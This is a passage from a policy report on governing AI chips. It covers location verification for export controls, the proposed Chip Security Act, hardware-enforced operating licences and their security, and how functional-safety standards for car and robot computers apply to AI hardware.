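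The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China. If a chip in Hanoi takes 3 milliseconds to answer a local server, the operator can conclude only that the chip is within 300 km of the server, an area that includes a large part of southern China. Each millisecond of delay in the equipment adds 100 km of uncertainty. Operators can narrow the area by using more servers, since the chip has to be close enough to each one to reply in the time measured.

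A smuggler who extracted a chip's private key could leave an impostor device where the chip is supposed to be and use the real chip in another country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

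The most thorough public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It compares methods of locating chips by how accurate and secure they are, and by whether outsiders can verify the result and repeat the check. Timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious cases, did better than video inspections, inventory software, mailing chips to an inspector and other location methods. Timed replies also cost less than inspections and scale better to large numbers of chips.

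CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was less cautious and put the cost of a software-only system at under $1 million. A system covering every exported chip, with inspectors to follow up its findings, will probably cost far more. CSET expects the method to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

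The check would probably raise many false alarms. If smugglers had taken 1% of a million exported chips, all of those failed the check, and network faults made 2% of the rest fail too, investigators would have 10,000 real cases among 29,800 alarms, so about two thirds of the alarms would be false. Investigators could do better by looking for sites where hundreds of chips fail together, since smugglers tend to move whole servers. They would still have to visit those sites, and Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

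CSET recommends letting companies try their own methods before BIS settles on one. After that, a single body should keep track of where each chip ought to be, even when it changes hands several times, and a certified third party should run the servers. Otherwise, a company that profits from selling chips could be responsible for reporting that its customers had smuggled them.

### The Chip Security Act

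The Chip Security Act, which Congress has debated since May 2025, would make location checks a legal condition of export. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would give the Commerce Department a year to require every covered chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location before export. The mechanism would have to use technology that was already "feasible and appropriate" when the bill became law, so the department should not be able to demand features that would take years to develop.

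The current draft allows three kinds of check, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They differ enormously in strength:

| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Facility inspection | Someone visits and looks for the chips | The owner can move them afterwards |
| Company attestation | The company states where the chips are | A smuggler can lie |
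| Location signal | The chip reports its location when it comes online | A chip kept offline sends nothing, and a thief may copy its key |

A company attestation is a statement signed by the company, and it lacks the cryptographic protection of an attestation by the chip itself. The smuggler CNAS described, who satisfied inspectors in Malaysia before moving the chips to China, could easily have signed one. If the law lets exporters choose among the three options, those with something to hide will choose the weakest.

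Supporters see this flexibility as an advantage. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, points out that companies could pick the method that suits them and that the Commerce Department could require more later. According to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, the text also rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area.

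*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises two questions about an earlier draft: how anyone would verify a chip's location after an attacker had compromised its secure area, and what would happen to an owner who faked the signals. CSIS also fears that buyers will lose trust in American chips if the rules are badly designed. That risk is real, but location checks alone reveal much less about a customer than a record of the work its chips are doing.

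The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the defence bill that Congress passes nearly every year.

### Can it be done?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers including NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

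Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA took a different position in private. *MIT Technology Review* published his account on November 12, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes it. Foster said that when technical safeguards came up, NVIDIA's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that its representatives "never put anything in writing". NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The account would be weak evidence on its own, because it comes from one politician with an interest in the bill.

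The CAIS Action Fund quotes NVIDIA calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and notes that working prototypes exist on H100s. It also objects to the trade associations' demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any requirement takes effect. Nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it, so the demand would postpone a requirement indefinitely. A trial on chips bound for a few high-risk countries would be a sensible compromise.

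On November 30, under pressure from Congress over smuggling, NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds," to use its Fleet Intelligence software. NVIDIA describes the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that chips are still where they should be.

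This is a condition of doing business with NVIDIA, not a law, so the company can change or drop it. It also leaves out American cloud companies and foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds. 100,000 GPUs is a small part of NVIDIA's sales, and Epoch AI estimates that the company sold more H20s than that in early 2024 alone. Still, the industry can no longer plausibly claim that it's infeasible to check where a cooperative customer's chips are.

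Doubt remains about customers who don't cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as free software that customers install to see where their chips are, monitor their condition and check their integrity cryptographically. When *Reuters* asked about the tool in 2025, NVIDIA would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. A smuggler with physical control of the chips has a strong motive to remove the software or make it report false information.

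Honest buyers will probably accept the requirement if it gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. The main drawback for customers who had already passed background checks is delay, and Rudometkin complained that they now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

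Even if the technology works perfectly, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore might be running ordinary services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, and the November rule on remote access partly answers it by making exporters consider who a data centre's customers are. Checking location is still useful, though, because an investigator would learn a great deal from finding a chip in Shenzhen that was recorded as being in Johor.

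### From location to safety

| Condition | Status in early December 2026 | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| January rule on H200-class chips | In force | The chip's performance, the buyer, its security and its remote users |
| November rule on remote access | In force, open to revision | Where the data centre's customers have their headquarters |
| Fleet Intelligence requirement | Company policy | The chip's identity and location |
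| Chip Security Act | Bill | The chip's location |

BIS can already make an export conditional on a laboratory test, a description of the buyer's security or a promise about how the buyer will handle model weights. It could use the same mechanism to require the buyer to follow a published safety framework, for example, or to report serious incidents to BIS. Congress might have to give BIS clearer authority for this, since the law behind these controls is about national security and foreign policy.

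The harder problem is that safety can change after the sale. A chip's TPP doesn't change, so one test before export is enough. Its location can change, which is why the Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence involve checks after delivery. The model on the chip, its inference budget and the tools it can use can all change in minutes, so a buyer could meet every safety condition on the day of delivery and load a dangerous model the next morning.

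Sellers and governments keep some influence over a buyer that wants more chips. Under the November rule, data centres that ignore the 90-day deadline may "face future export restrictions". This threat should work well against a cloud company that has to buy new chips every year to stay competitive. It will have little effect on a buyer that already has all the chips it needs. Foster plans to address this in 2027 with a bill that would require chips to have a licence to operate.

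Export conditions also mostly don't apply to the computers in cars and robots. NVIDIA advertises 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second for the Jetson T5000 robot module, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations. BIS doesn't count the skipped calculations, so the module's TPP is only about 4,100. These controls don't apply to chips that score below 4,800 and aren't meant for data centres. A manufacturer therefore doesn't need a licence under these rules to ship the T5000 to most of the world, even though the robot it controls may have a tenth of a second to avoid hitting someone.

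## Could a chip refuse to run without a licence?

A chip could be built to run only with a licence. Intel has already sold processors with features that stay locked until the customer buys a licence, as Ansari points out. An operating licence would extend the lock to most or all of the chip and let an outside authority decide whether to unlock it. Because the owner would have to keep renewing the licence, the authority would keep some control long after the sale. But as of late 2026, operating licences for AI chips exist only as designs and partial prototypes, and they work much better for limiting how much a chip computes than for assessing what it does.

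### From request to expiry

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a licence cycle with five steps:

1. The chip generates a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and its owner sends the number to the authority.
2. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that number, which carries an allowance of work.
3. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuits. An old licence fails because it belongs to an old number.
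4. The chip adds the allowance to a counter and subtracts from it with every operation.
5. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

The authority switches a chip off by not renewing its licence. Petrie chose this arrangement because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, and receives an allowance of 10^21:

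10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would use 100,000 of these licences. If it ran on 25,000 chips, each chip would need four, so the authority would have several chances to stop the run.

The same allowance lasts far longer when the chip is reasoning for a single user. Decoding needs only about two operations for each byte the chip reads from memory, and an H100 reads 3.35 TB a second, so it performs about 6.7 × 10^12 operations a second:

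10^21 ÷ (6.7 × 10^12) ≈ 150 million seconds ≈ 4.7 years

In that time, a model that reads 50 GB per token could generate ten billion tokens. A licence that a training cluster must renew every 12 days would therefore let a chip doing real-time reasoning run without renewal for most of its working life.

Counting something other than operations would fix this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions memory transfers, which would suit decoding much better. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. These measure how long the chip has been in use, so training and inference use up the allowance at the same rate. The paper's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, or just under a week at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second.

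The authority also has to decide how long a licence lasts. In these designs it can't recall a licence once issued, so a chip with a fresh 11.6-day allowance can keep running for that long after the authority discovers a problem. OpenAI's Control Room, by comparison, can halt a job in 35 seconds. Licences lasting only minutes would give the authority faster control, but a brief network fault would then stop every chip that relied on that network. Petrie suggests licences valid for days, which is sensible for cutting off a smuggler but far too slow for an emergency stop.

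### Three ways to build it

**Firmware-based offline licensing** is the quickest option. In Petrie's 2024 design, each licence is a small file that specifies one chip, an allowance and a licence number. The chip records the highest number it has used and rejects any licence whose number isn't higher. The owner can load several licences in advance, so the chip doesn't need a permanent connection. Public documents suggest that the H100 already has the security features this requires.

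Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Licensing is probably simpler to implement than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because the chip doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. One constraint is that the secure memory used to record spent licences may have little free space. If it had room for only 100 licences over five years, each would have to last about 18 days.

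**Embedded off-switches** would make the lock part of the chip's circuits. Petrie's 2025 design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each one generates its own nonce, keeps its own counter and controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. They take up little space:

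10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors ÷ 80 billion transistors = 0.5% of the chip

Ansari thinks it would be hard to fit each block into 40,000 transistors once engineers add protection against physical attack. But even blocks twice the size would take up only 1% of the chip, so the extra design work is probably a bigger burden than the extra space. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block needed two licences a day, the authority would have to issue about 230,000 signatures a second.

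**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees** (flexHEG), the most ambitious of the three, add a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this a "guarantee processor" and proposes that the enclosure permanently disable the chip if it detects tampering. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through an "interlock", where the guarantee processor can read and block it. The guarantee processor runs software, so authorised parties could later change the rules it enforces.

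The enclosure is hard to engineer. It has to keep intruders out while releasing up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single NVIDIA B200. Nobody should be able to open it, even for repairs, so a sealed box of several chips would need spares inside. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on the market had the top rating in FIPS 140, the American standard for the physical security of cryptographic equipment.

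### Which safety rules a chip could enforce

| Requirement | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switches | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a stolen chip from working | Yes, with weak physical protection | Yes | Yes |
| Limit how much one chip computes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit the total computation behind one model | Only by adding up licences | Only by adding up licences | Yes, in the design |
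| Prove that someone ran a safety evaluation | No, but a regulator could require proof before renewal | No, but a regulator could require proof before renewal | Yes, in the design |
| Limit the inference budget for one task | No | No | Perhaps, if the software declares each task |
| Decide whether an action is harmful | No | No | No |

Capping the computation behind one model is harder than capping one chip, because thousands of chips contribute and developers can pause a run and resume it later. Petrie and Aarne would attach a list to all the data that chips exchange, showing how many operations each contributing chip had performed. Listing each chip separately prevents double counting when data goes back and forth. The system could halt any workload at 10^26 operations. To stop a developer from restarting where the last run stopped, it could hold back data from outside for three months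 unless an auditor had vouched for it. A run of 10^27 operations would then take more than two years.

Proving that someone ran an evaluation depends on workload attestation, which is signed evidence of what a chip has computed. The chip's security hardware would sign a record of the model, the test program and the result. Ansari notes that a developer could in principle use this record to prove a safety evaluation's result without revealing the model's weights. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security have been working on similar records for training. In early 2025 NVIDIA's supporting technology worked only within a single server, although the company planned to extend it.

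Attestation alone can't stop a developer from running other software and producing no record of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining attestation with firmware licences, so that an owner gets the next licence only after auditors receive evidence that the chips followed the rules. This is the most practical way to make a chip's operation depend on a safety requirement, because the chip only has to check a signature and people can assess the evidence.

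Even sound evidence can show only that a model passed a particular test, not that the test was any good. A chip could check a digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm that the model it is loading is the one that passed. But the fingerprint stays the same if the operator gives the model a hundred times the inference budget it had in the test, and a larger budget can bring out dangerous abilities.

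A chip might also detect the type of work it is doing, which would make an "inference only" licence possible. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested it on workloads designed to evade it. A 5% error rate is tolerable for choosing which data centres to inspect but far too high for switching off chips, since a company running 1,000 jobs a day might lose 50 of them to mistakes.

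None of the three designs can detect whether an action is harmful. A driving model performs much the same multiplications whether it decides to brake or to accelerate, and only the numbers differ. Judging the decision would require interpreting those numbers for that stretch of road. Petrie and Aarne suggest running a language model on secure hardware nearby to inspect a chip's activity, but it would look for disguised workloads rather than harmful actions.

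Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, accept this limit and propose giving a deployed AI agent a periodic computing budget in the form of a signed licence. Hardware would supply facts, such as which model ran and how much computing it used, and a separate process that people could challenge would decide whether the agent had done harm. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the scheme, which probably makes it unsuitable for cars, because a car can kill someone long before its licence is next renewed.

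### Would the checks slow a fast model?

Checking a licence every few days doesn't noticeably slow a chip, and a simple counter shouldn't either. The delay matters if each piece of work needs approval before the chip runs it.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) measured that delay on a working prototype. The prototype protects against faulty or compromised software and was not built for regulation, but the mechanism is similar. A separate circuit board approves each job, in this case one matrix multiplication, by encrypting the complete instructions together with a sequence number. A gate in front of the AI accelerator decrypts the job, checks all of it, confirms that the number is new and only then starts the accelerator. In tests with a small language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs. It blocked all 14,700 attempts to run an altered job or repeat an old one.

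Each check added about 10 microseconds, or between 0.5% and 1.4% of the time the job took. One pass through the model involves 210 jobs, so the checks add about 2.1 milliseconds per pass. A car at 108 km/h travels about 6 centimetres in that time.

The same delay would severely slow the fastest hardware. A Groq 3 LPX running Gemma 4 takes about 0.29 milliseconds per token. Adding 2.1 milliseconds to each token would cut its speed from 3,431 tokens a second to about 420. Approving all the work for a token as a single job would restore it to about 3,300. El-Hadedy's prototype also runs on a slow, inexpensive chip, and the gate itself takes less than 4 of the 10 microseconds, so a purpose-built version should be faster.

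Those figures exclude the time the authority takes to approve a job and send its approval. If the authority were 1,000 km away, the signal's round trip alone would take at least 10 milliseconds, long enough for the LPX to write 34 tokens. Time-critical systems therefore need approval in advance, with the checking done on or beside the chip.

FlexHEG would add different overheads. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 would need about 3% of its computing power to encrypt everything it exchanges with neighbouring chips, and about 11% to encrypt everything it exchanges with its own memory. A chip could spare that computing power during single-user decoding, which leaves most of its arithmetic units idle. Delay is the bigger worry, because chips that share a model have to exchange data many times for every token. Ansari found no published answer to how much performance a chip would lose if all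 its data had to go through a guarantee processor.

Some rules designed for training would also be unworkable in a moving machine. Petrie and Aarne consider delaying incoming data by a few seconds to keep people from secretly combining several smaller training runs, but a robot can't wait that long for its camera images. The delay wouldn't apply to small amounts of data, but cameras produce a lot, so moving machines would need an exemption.

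### When a licence lapses in motion

A strict version of either of Petrie's designs would stop a car's chip at once if the licence ran out while the car was moving. Ansari describes a scheme that instead slows an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. That makes a stolen data-centre chip nearly worthless, but in a moving car it is hardly safer than stopping the chip entirely. A driving model that normally needs 99 milliseconds to plan a path would need almost ten seconds. At 108 km/h, the car would travel nearly 300 metres in that time, whereas firm braking would stop it in about 75 metres.

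A well-designed car needs a way to stop safely if its main computer fails, whatever the cause. Broken parts usually affect one car at a time, but if chips needed a licence to run, a fault at the licensing authority could disable a whole fleet in the same hour. If thousands of cars stopped on busy roads at once, people might get hurt even if every backup system worked perfectly.

In the embedded design, each block has its own counter, so if some reached zero before others, the chip might produce wrong answers before it stopped. A backup system can easily take over when the main computer stops sending instructions, but instructions that are wrong yet plausible are harder to detect.

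Starting the car could also be a problem. In the embedded design, every counter resets to zero when the power goes off, so a car in an underground garage with no signal couldn't get the licence it needed to leave. The firmware design loses the rest of the current licence, but it can load a spare. Petrie had data-centre chips in mind, as he did in his earlier paper. Those chips rarely lose power, so these problems come from adapting the idea to vehicles.

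The best solution is probably to check the licence only when the machine is parked and to make each licence last much longer than any trip. The brakes and the circuits that control them should never need a licence. This would give up the ability to stop a dangerous vehicle mid-journey, but a licence that lasts for days would do that poorly anyway. This solution wouldn't help a drone that loses its licence in the air, because it can't safely stop there.

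### How secure would the lock be?

All three designs have to withstand an attacker who owns the chip and can work on it in private. The firmware version is the weakest, because existing chips have limited protection against physical attack. Petrie expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The embedded version should be considerably stronger. Petrie and Aarne concede that even the best enclosures available today would probably not keep out a determined state. Manufacturers of current commercial chips don't design their security features to stop physical attacks, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

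Ansari argues that the lock doesn't have to be perfect. Breaking it should cost companies and criminals more than complying with the rules. States can break almost any lock, so their attempts should leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

That standard works better for training than for inference. Petrie's embedded design aims to prevent the unlocking of 10,000 chips or more, a reasonable goal when a dangerous training run needs at least that many. Running a finished model may take only eight chips in one server, or a single chip in a robot. If unlocking each chip took weeks of laboratory work, an attacker could never unlock enough for a training cluster but could still unlock the one needed to run a robot.

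The authority would also be a target. In August 2025, a week after the Chinese government summoned NVIDIA over American proposals to track chips, the company wrote that its products had no kill switches and that adding them would be a "gift" to hackers and hostile actors, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The offline designs partly address this because they have no "off" command for a hacker to send. But Petrie acknowledges that anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and that destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Careful backups and splitting the key among several holders would reduce both risks but not eliminate them, and NVIDIA is right that chips without a lock don't have them.

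### Ratings and prototypes

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. Six have two ratings each because their easy and hard versions differ so much.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems exist | Cloud providers' records; recognizing workloads when users cooperate; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cloud access control; export controls; compute reporting |
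| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Recognizing disguised workloads; checks on customers' identity; location checks by software; chip registries; attestation with existing security features; limits on networks outside the chip; controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip; attestation of workloads; proof of training; flexHEG claims; attestation that withstands states; embedded off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
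| Speculative | A concept only | Joint approval of training runs by several parties; network limits built into the chip; political acceptance of remote disablement |

The mechanisms in the top row mostly show what people are doing with chips or control who gets them. Nearly all the mechanisms that could make a chip refuse to work are in the bottom two rows. Petrie's firmware licence isn't rated separately, but it relies on existing security features, which would put it closer to "near-term".

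By late 2026 engineers had demonstrated several of the parts separately. Commercial AI chips can sign statements about their own firmware. An early flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in detail, which could help reveal what kind of work the chip is doing. El-Hadedy's gate, which came seven months after Ansari's ratings, is the closest to a chip that refuses unapproved work. The gate controls a small accelerator running a model with about 135 million weights, and its security depends on nobody physically attacking the hardware. It checks only the instructions for each job, so someone could change the model's weights in memory without the gate detecting it.

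Sastry and colleagues thought that remote enforcement had significant downsides and might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high. They would have limited it to particular cases, such as when authorities need to act quickly. But if licences last for days or months, enforcement can't be much faster than that.

### Foster's planned bill

Representative Bill Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require operating licences for advanced GPUs and a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). As of mid-November, the bill was still a plan and its details could change.

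In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk from soon after the Chip Security Act was introduced, Foster described how such a licence would work. Each time a chip started up, it would check a trusted internal clock and refuse to start if its licence had expired. Owners would renew about every six months. He said the Act, as introduced, called for a study of such licences but did not require them.

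A licence check at start-up would be safer for moving machines than a counter that could run out while they are in motion. But it would be easier to evade, because a server that never restarted could keep running on an expired licence. A rule could require regular restarts, which data centres could schedule fairly easily.

A six-month licence would give a developer with 25,000 H100s enough time to start and finish a 116-day training run at California's threshold. Foster mainly wants renewal to keep companies in regular contact with the authority. If a company stopped reporting how it was using its chips, the authority could raise the matter when the company next needed a licence.

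Foster calls the conditions for getting a licence his "endgame". He hopes that international AI safety conferences will eventually negotiate them, with several countries sharing control of the signing key. The conditions could include a safety evaluation or a limit on how operators use a model. The chip would enforce them only indirectly, by checking that the licence had been signed.

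## What does safety certification of car and robot computers show?

Carmakers and robot makers already buy AI computers that come with safety evidence. These products show that a chip maker can build safety features into an AI chip before it knows which machines will use it, and can estimate how often the hardware will fail dangerously. The evidence covers the computer much better than the model running on it. Chip makers produce this evidence because their customers would struggle to get a car or robot approved, insured or sold without it, not because of government restrictions on chip sales.

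### From a hazard to a failure rate

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, starts with the vehicle and works down to the chip. Engineers define a function, such as automatic steering, and list the ways it could malfunction in different driving situations. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains how they score each hazardous event. Exposure, from 0 to 4, measures how often the situation arises. Severity, from 0 to 3, measures how badly people could get hurt. Controllability, also from 0 to 3, measures how hard it would be for an ordinary driver to prevent the harm. If none of the scores is zero, their sum gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL):

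10 = ASIL D, 9 = ASIL C, 8 = ASIL B, 7 = ASIL A

Lower totals call only for normal good engineering.

Suppose a steering aid cuts out on a fast road. Exposure scores 4 because the situation is common, severity scores 3 because the fault could kill someone, and controllability scores 1 because almost any driver can correct the steering. The total of 8 corresponds to ASIL B. In a car with no driver, controllability scores 3, which raises the same fault to ASIL D. Schildbach therefore expects automated vehicles to need high levels for most of their safety goals.

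Each level has numerical targets for random hardware faults, such as a stuck transistor. The failure rates below come from Schildbach, and the chip makers Infineon and Renesas publish the coverage targets for their customers.

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous random failures per hour | 10^-7 | 10^-7 | 10^-8 |
| Coverage of faults that could cause harm on their own | 90% | 97% | 99% |
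| Coverage of hidden faults that could cause harm together with another | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Engineers usually measure failure rates in FIT, or failures per billion hours, so the ASIL D limit is 10 FIT. If a million cars each drove 400 hours a year, a function that just met the limit would fail dangerously about four times a year across the fleet. The limit for aviation's top safety level is ten times stricter, according to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020).

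Coverage makes such low rates possible. If a computer's parts have 500 FIT of faults that could be dangerous, safety mechanisms that catch 99% of them leave 5 FIT, which is within the limit, while mechanisms that catch 97% leave 15 FIT, which exceeds it.

The sensors, computer and actuators behind a function share the 10 FIT limit. Schildbach gives the example of a 3 FIT controller, which leaves 7 FIT for everything else. The controller's maker can sell it as a "safety element out of context", meaning the maker assessed the part without knowing the vehicle and stated the conditions under which the rating holds. This kind of assessment is the closest existing model for certifying a general-purpose AI chip.

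ISO 26262 isn't law in the United States or the European Union, but Schildbach explains that it matters in court, because a manufacturer facing a liability claim is in a much better position if it can show that it followed industry best practice.

### A second processor

Engineers catch faults by adding hardware that monitors other hardware. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, 2023) describes the main methods. In **lockstep**, two identical cores run the same program, one slightly behind the other, and a circuit compares their results. Because of the delay, a voltage spike hits the cores at different points in the program and causes different errors, which the comparison reveals. A **watchdog** is a timer that raises an alarm if the main computer stops sending regular signals. A **safety island** is a small, separate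 processor that supervises the powerful one and can put the machine into a safe state, such as parked at the roadside.

All of this has to happen within the fault-tolerant time interval, the longest time a fault can last before it becomes dangerous. For example, a car might leave its lane 200 milliseconds after its steering computer freezes. If the watchdog expects a signal every 50 milliseconds and reacts after two missed signals, detection could take 100 milliseconds, leaving the backup 100 milliseconds to take control.

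NVIDIA's Thor chip has an island with its own power supply and clocks, and there is a further safety microcontroller on the circuit board outside the chip. NVIDIA uses an ASIL D label in its advertising. According to its safety brief for the industrial version, the chip's development process, which addresses design mistakes, complies with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D, but the chip itself meets ASIL B for random faults. On IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, NVIDIA calls the chip "compatible" with level 2 of 4 for random faults and the island with level 3.

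A carmaker can still reach ASIL D, the highest level, by using two sufficiently independent parts that can each keep the car safe, so that neither has to meet that level alone. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses three channels and a voter that follows any two channels that agree. The voter needs only ASIL B measures, and at that level ISO 26262 doesn't require a numerical analysis of random faults.

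Some machines can't easily reach a safe state. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 was developed around functions that can switch off when they fail, whereas an automated car has to keep driving until it can stop somewhere safe. Cutting the power makes an industrial robot arm safe, but it makes a humanoid fall over, possibly onto someone.

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 13849, which All About Circuits describes as the counterpart of ISO 26262. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the standard's method to a design that relies on two contactors, which are heavy-duty electrical switches. Engineers combine the number of times each switch can operate before it wears out, the share of its failures that are dangerous, and the share of those that the system detects. They also assume that 10% of dangerous failures hit both switches at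 once, because both are exposed to the robot's heat and vibration.

### When every part works

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. The sensors and computer worked, so lockstep cores would not have caught the error, because they would all have produced the same output.

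ISO 26262 excludes this kind of accident because it covers only departures from intended behaviour. Schildbach notes that the safety of the intended behaviour itself is outside the standard's scope. That exclusion made sense for airbags, whose intended behaviour is simple, but for a reasoning model it leaves out most of what people worry about.

Three newer documents address the gap:

- **ISO 21448** (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for conditions that could mislead a working system, such as low sun or an oddly shaped load, then improve the system or restrict where it may drive. They also have to search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of. To decide how much risk is acceptable, it refers mostly to ISO 26262, according to *Risk Management Core* (2023).
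- **ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) applies to AI in road vehicles. It adds requirements for training data, testing and monitoring the model after release.
- **UL 4600** calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an autonomous product is acceptably safe. It requires developers to document their hazards but mostly leaves the choice of methods and pass marks to them.

These standards ask the right questions, but none of them can give a misjudgement rate as solid as the 10 FIT for hardware. Engineers can calculate a hardware failure rate from data on each component. There is no equivalent for a neural network, so the direct approach is to test it. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous misjudgements happen less than once in 10^8 hours, a carmaker would have to drive for:

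3 ÷ 10^-8 = 300 million hours ≈ 34,000 years

without a single one. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years. Strictly speaking, Schildbach adds, the carmaker couldn't change the system during the test. Simulation helps, but only as far as the simulated roads contain the surprises of real ones.

These standards keep up with hardware better than the AI laws do in one respect. ISO 26262 requires engineers to analyse the effects of any change to a certified system, including a new chip. Evidence under ISO 21448 is likewise specific to a particular combination of model, sensors and computer. A carmaker that fitted a faster computer and let the driving model reason for longer would have to check which tests to repeat. A compute threshold would not require this check.

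### A simple controller with the last word

Nobody can verify a large model completely, but engineers can add a simpler controller that they can verify and let it override the model. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, known as Simplex, in 2001. The complex controller runs the machine as long as the simple one could still bring it back to safety. When the machine is about to move beyond the point where that is possible, the simple controller takes over.

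For braking, the boundary of the region is easy to calculate:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car moving at 30 metres per second that can react in 0.1 seconds and slow down by 6 metres per second every second travels 3 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, so it needs 78 metres to stop. If something solid is 78 metres ahead and the learned model hasn't braked, the simple controller brakes without having to identify the object. The rule is short enough for engineers to check every case, and it works however long the model spends reasoning.

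The Tempe car had a system of this general kind, automatic emergency braking fitted by its manufacturer, Volvo. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The simple controller can also be wrong. If it brakes hard on a motorway for a drifting plastic bag, the car behind may crash into the braking car, so manufacturers tend to make such systems intervene late. The controller also needs its own way to detect obstacles, because if it gets its list of obstacles from the learned model, it will miss whatever the model missed. Many bad decisions never trigger the controller. For example, a car that misreads a police officer's hand signal may drive into a closed street, but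 slowly and smoothly.

A supervisor that could reason in words would need far more computing power than certified hardware now offers. Thor's safety island, the part of the computer with the strongest safety rating, can execute about 12 billion simple instructions a second. A language model with 2 billion weights needs about 4 billion operations per token, so the island could generate only roughly three tokens a second, even with unlimited memory bandwidth.

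### What NVIDIA has had certified

NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026 to bring its car safety technology to factory and warehouse robots. It consists of IGX Thor, the industrial version of the Thor computer; Halos OS, the software that handles faults and isolates safety functions from everything else; and an inspection lab. Agility, the first customer, is building IGX Thor and part of the software into the system its humanoid robot Digit uses to detect people.

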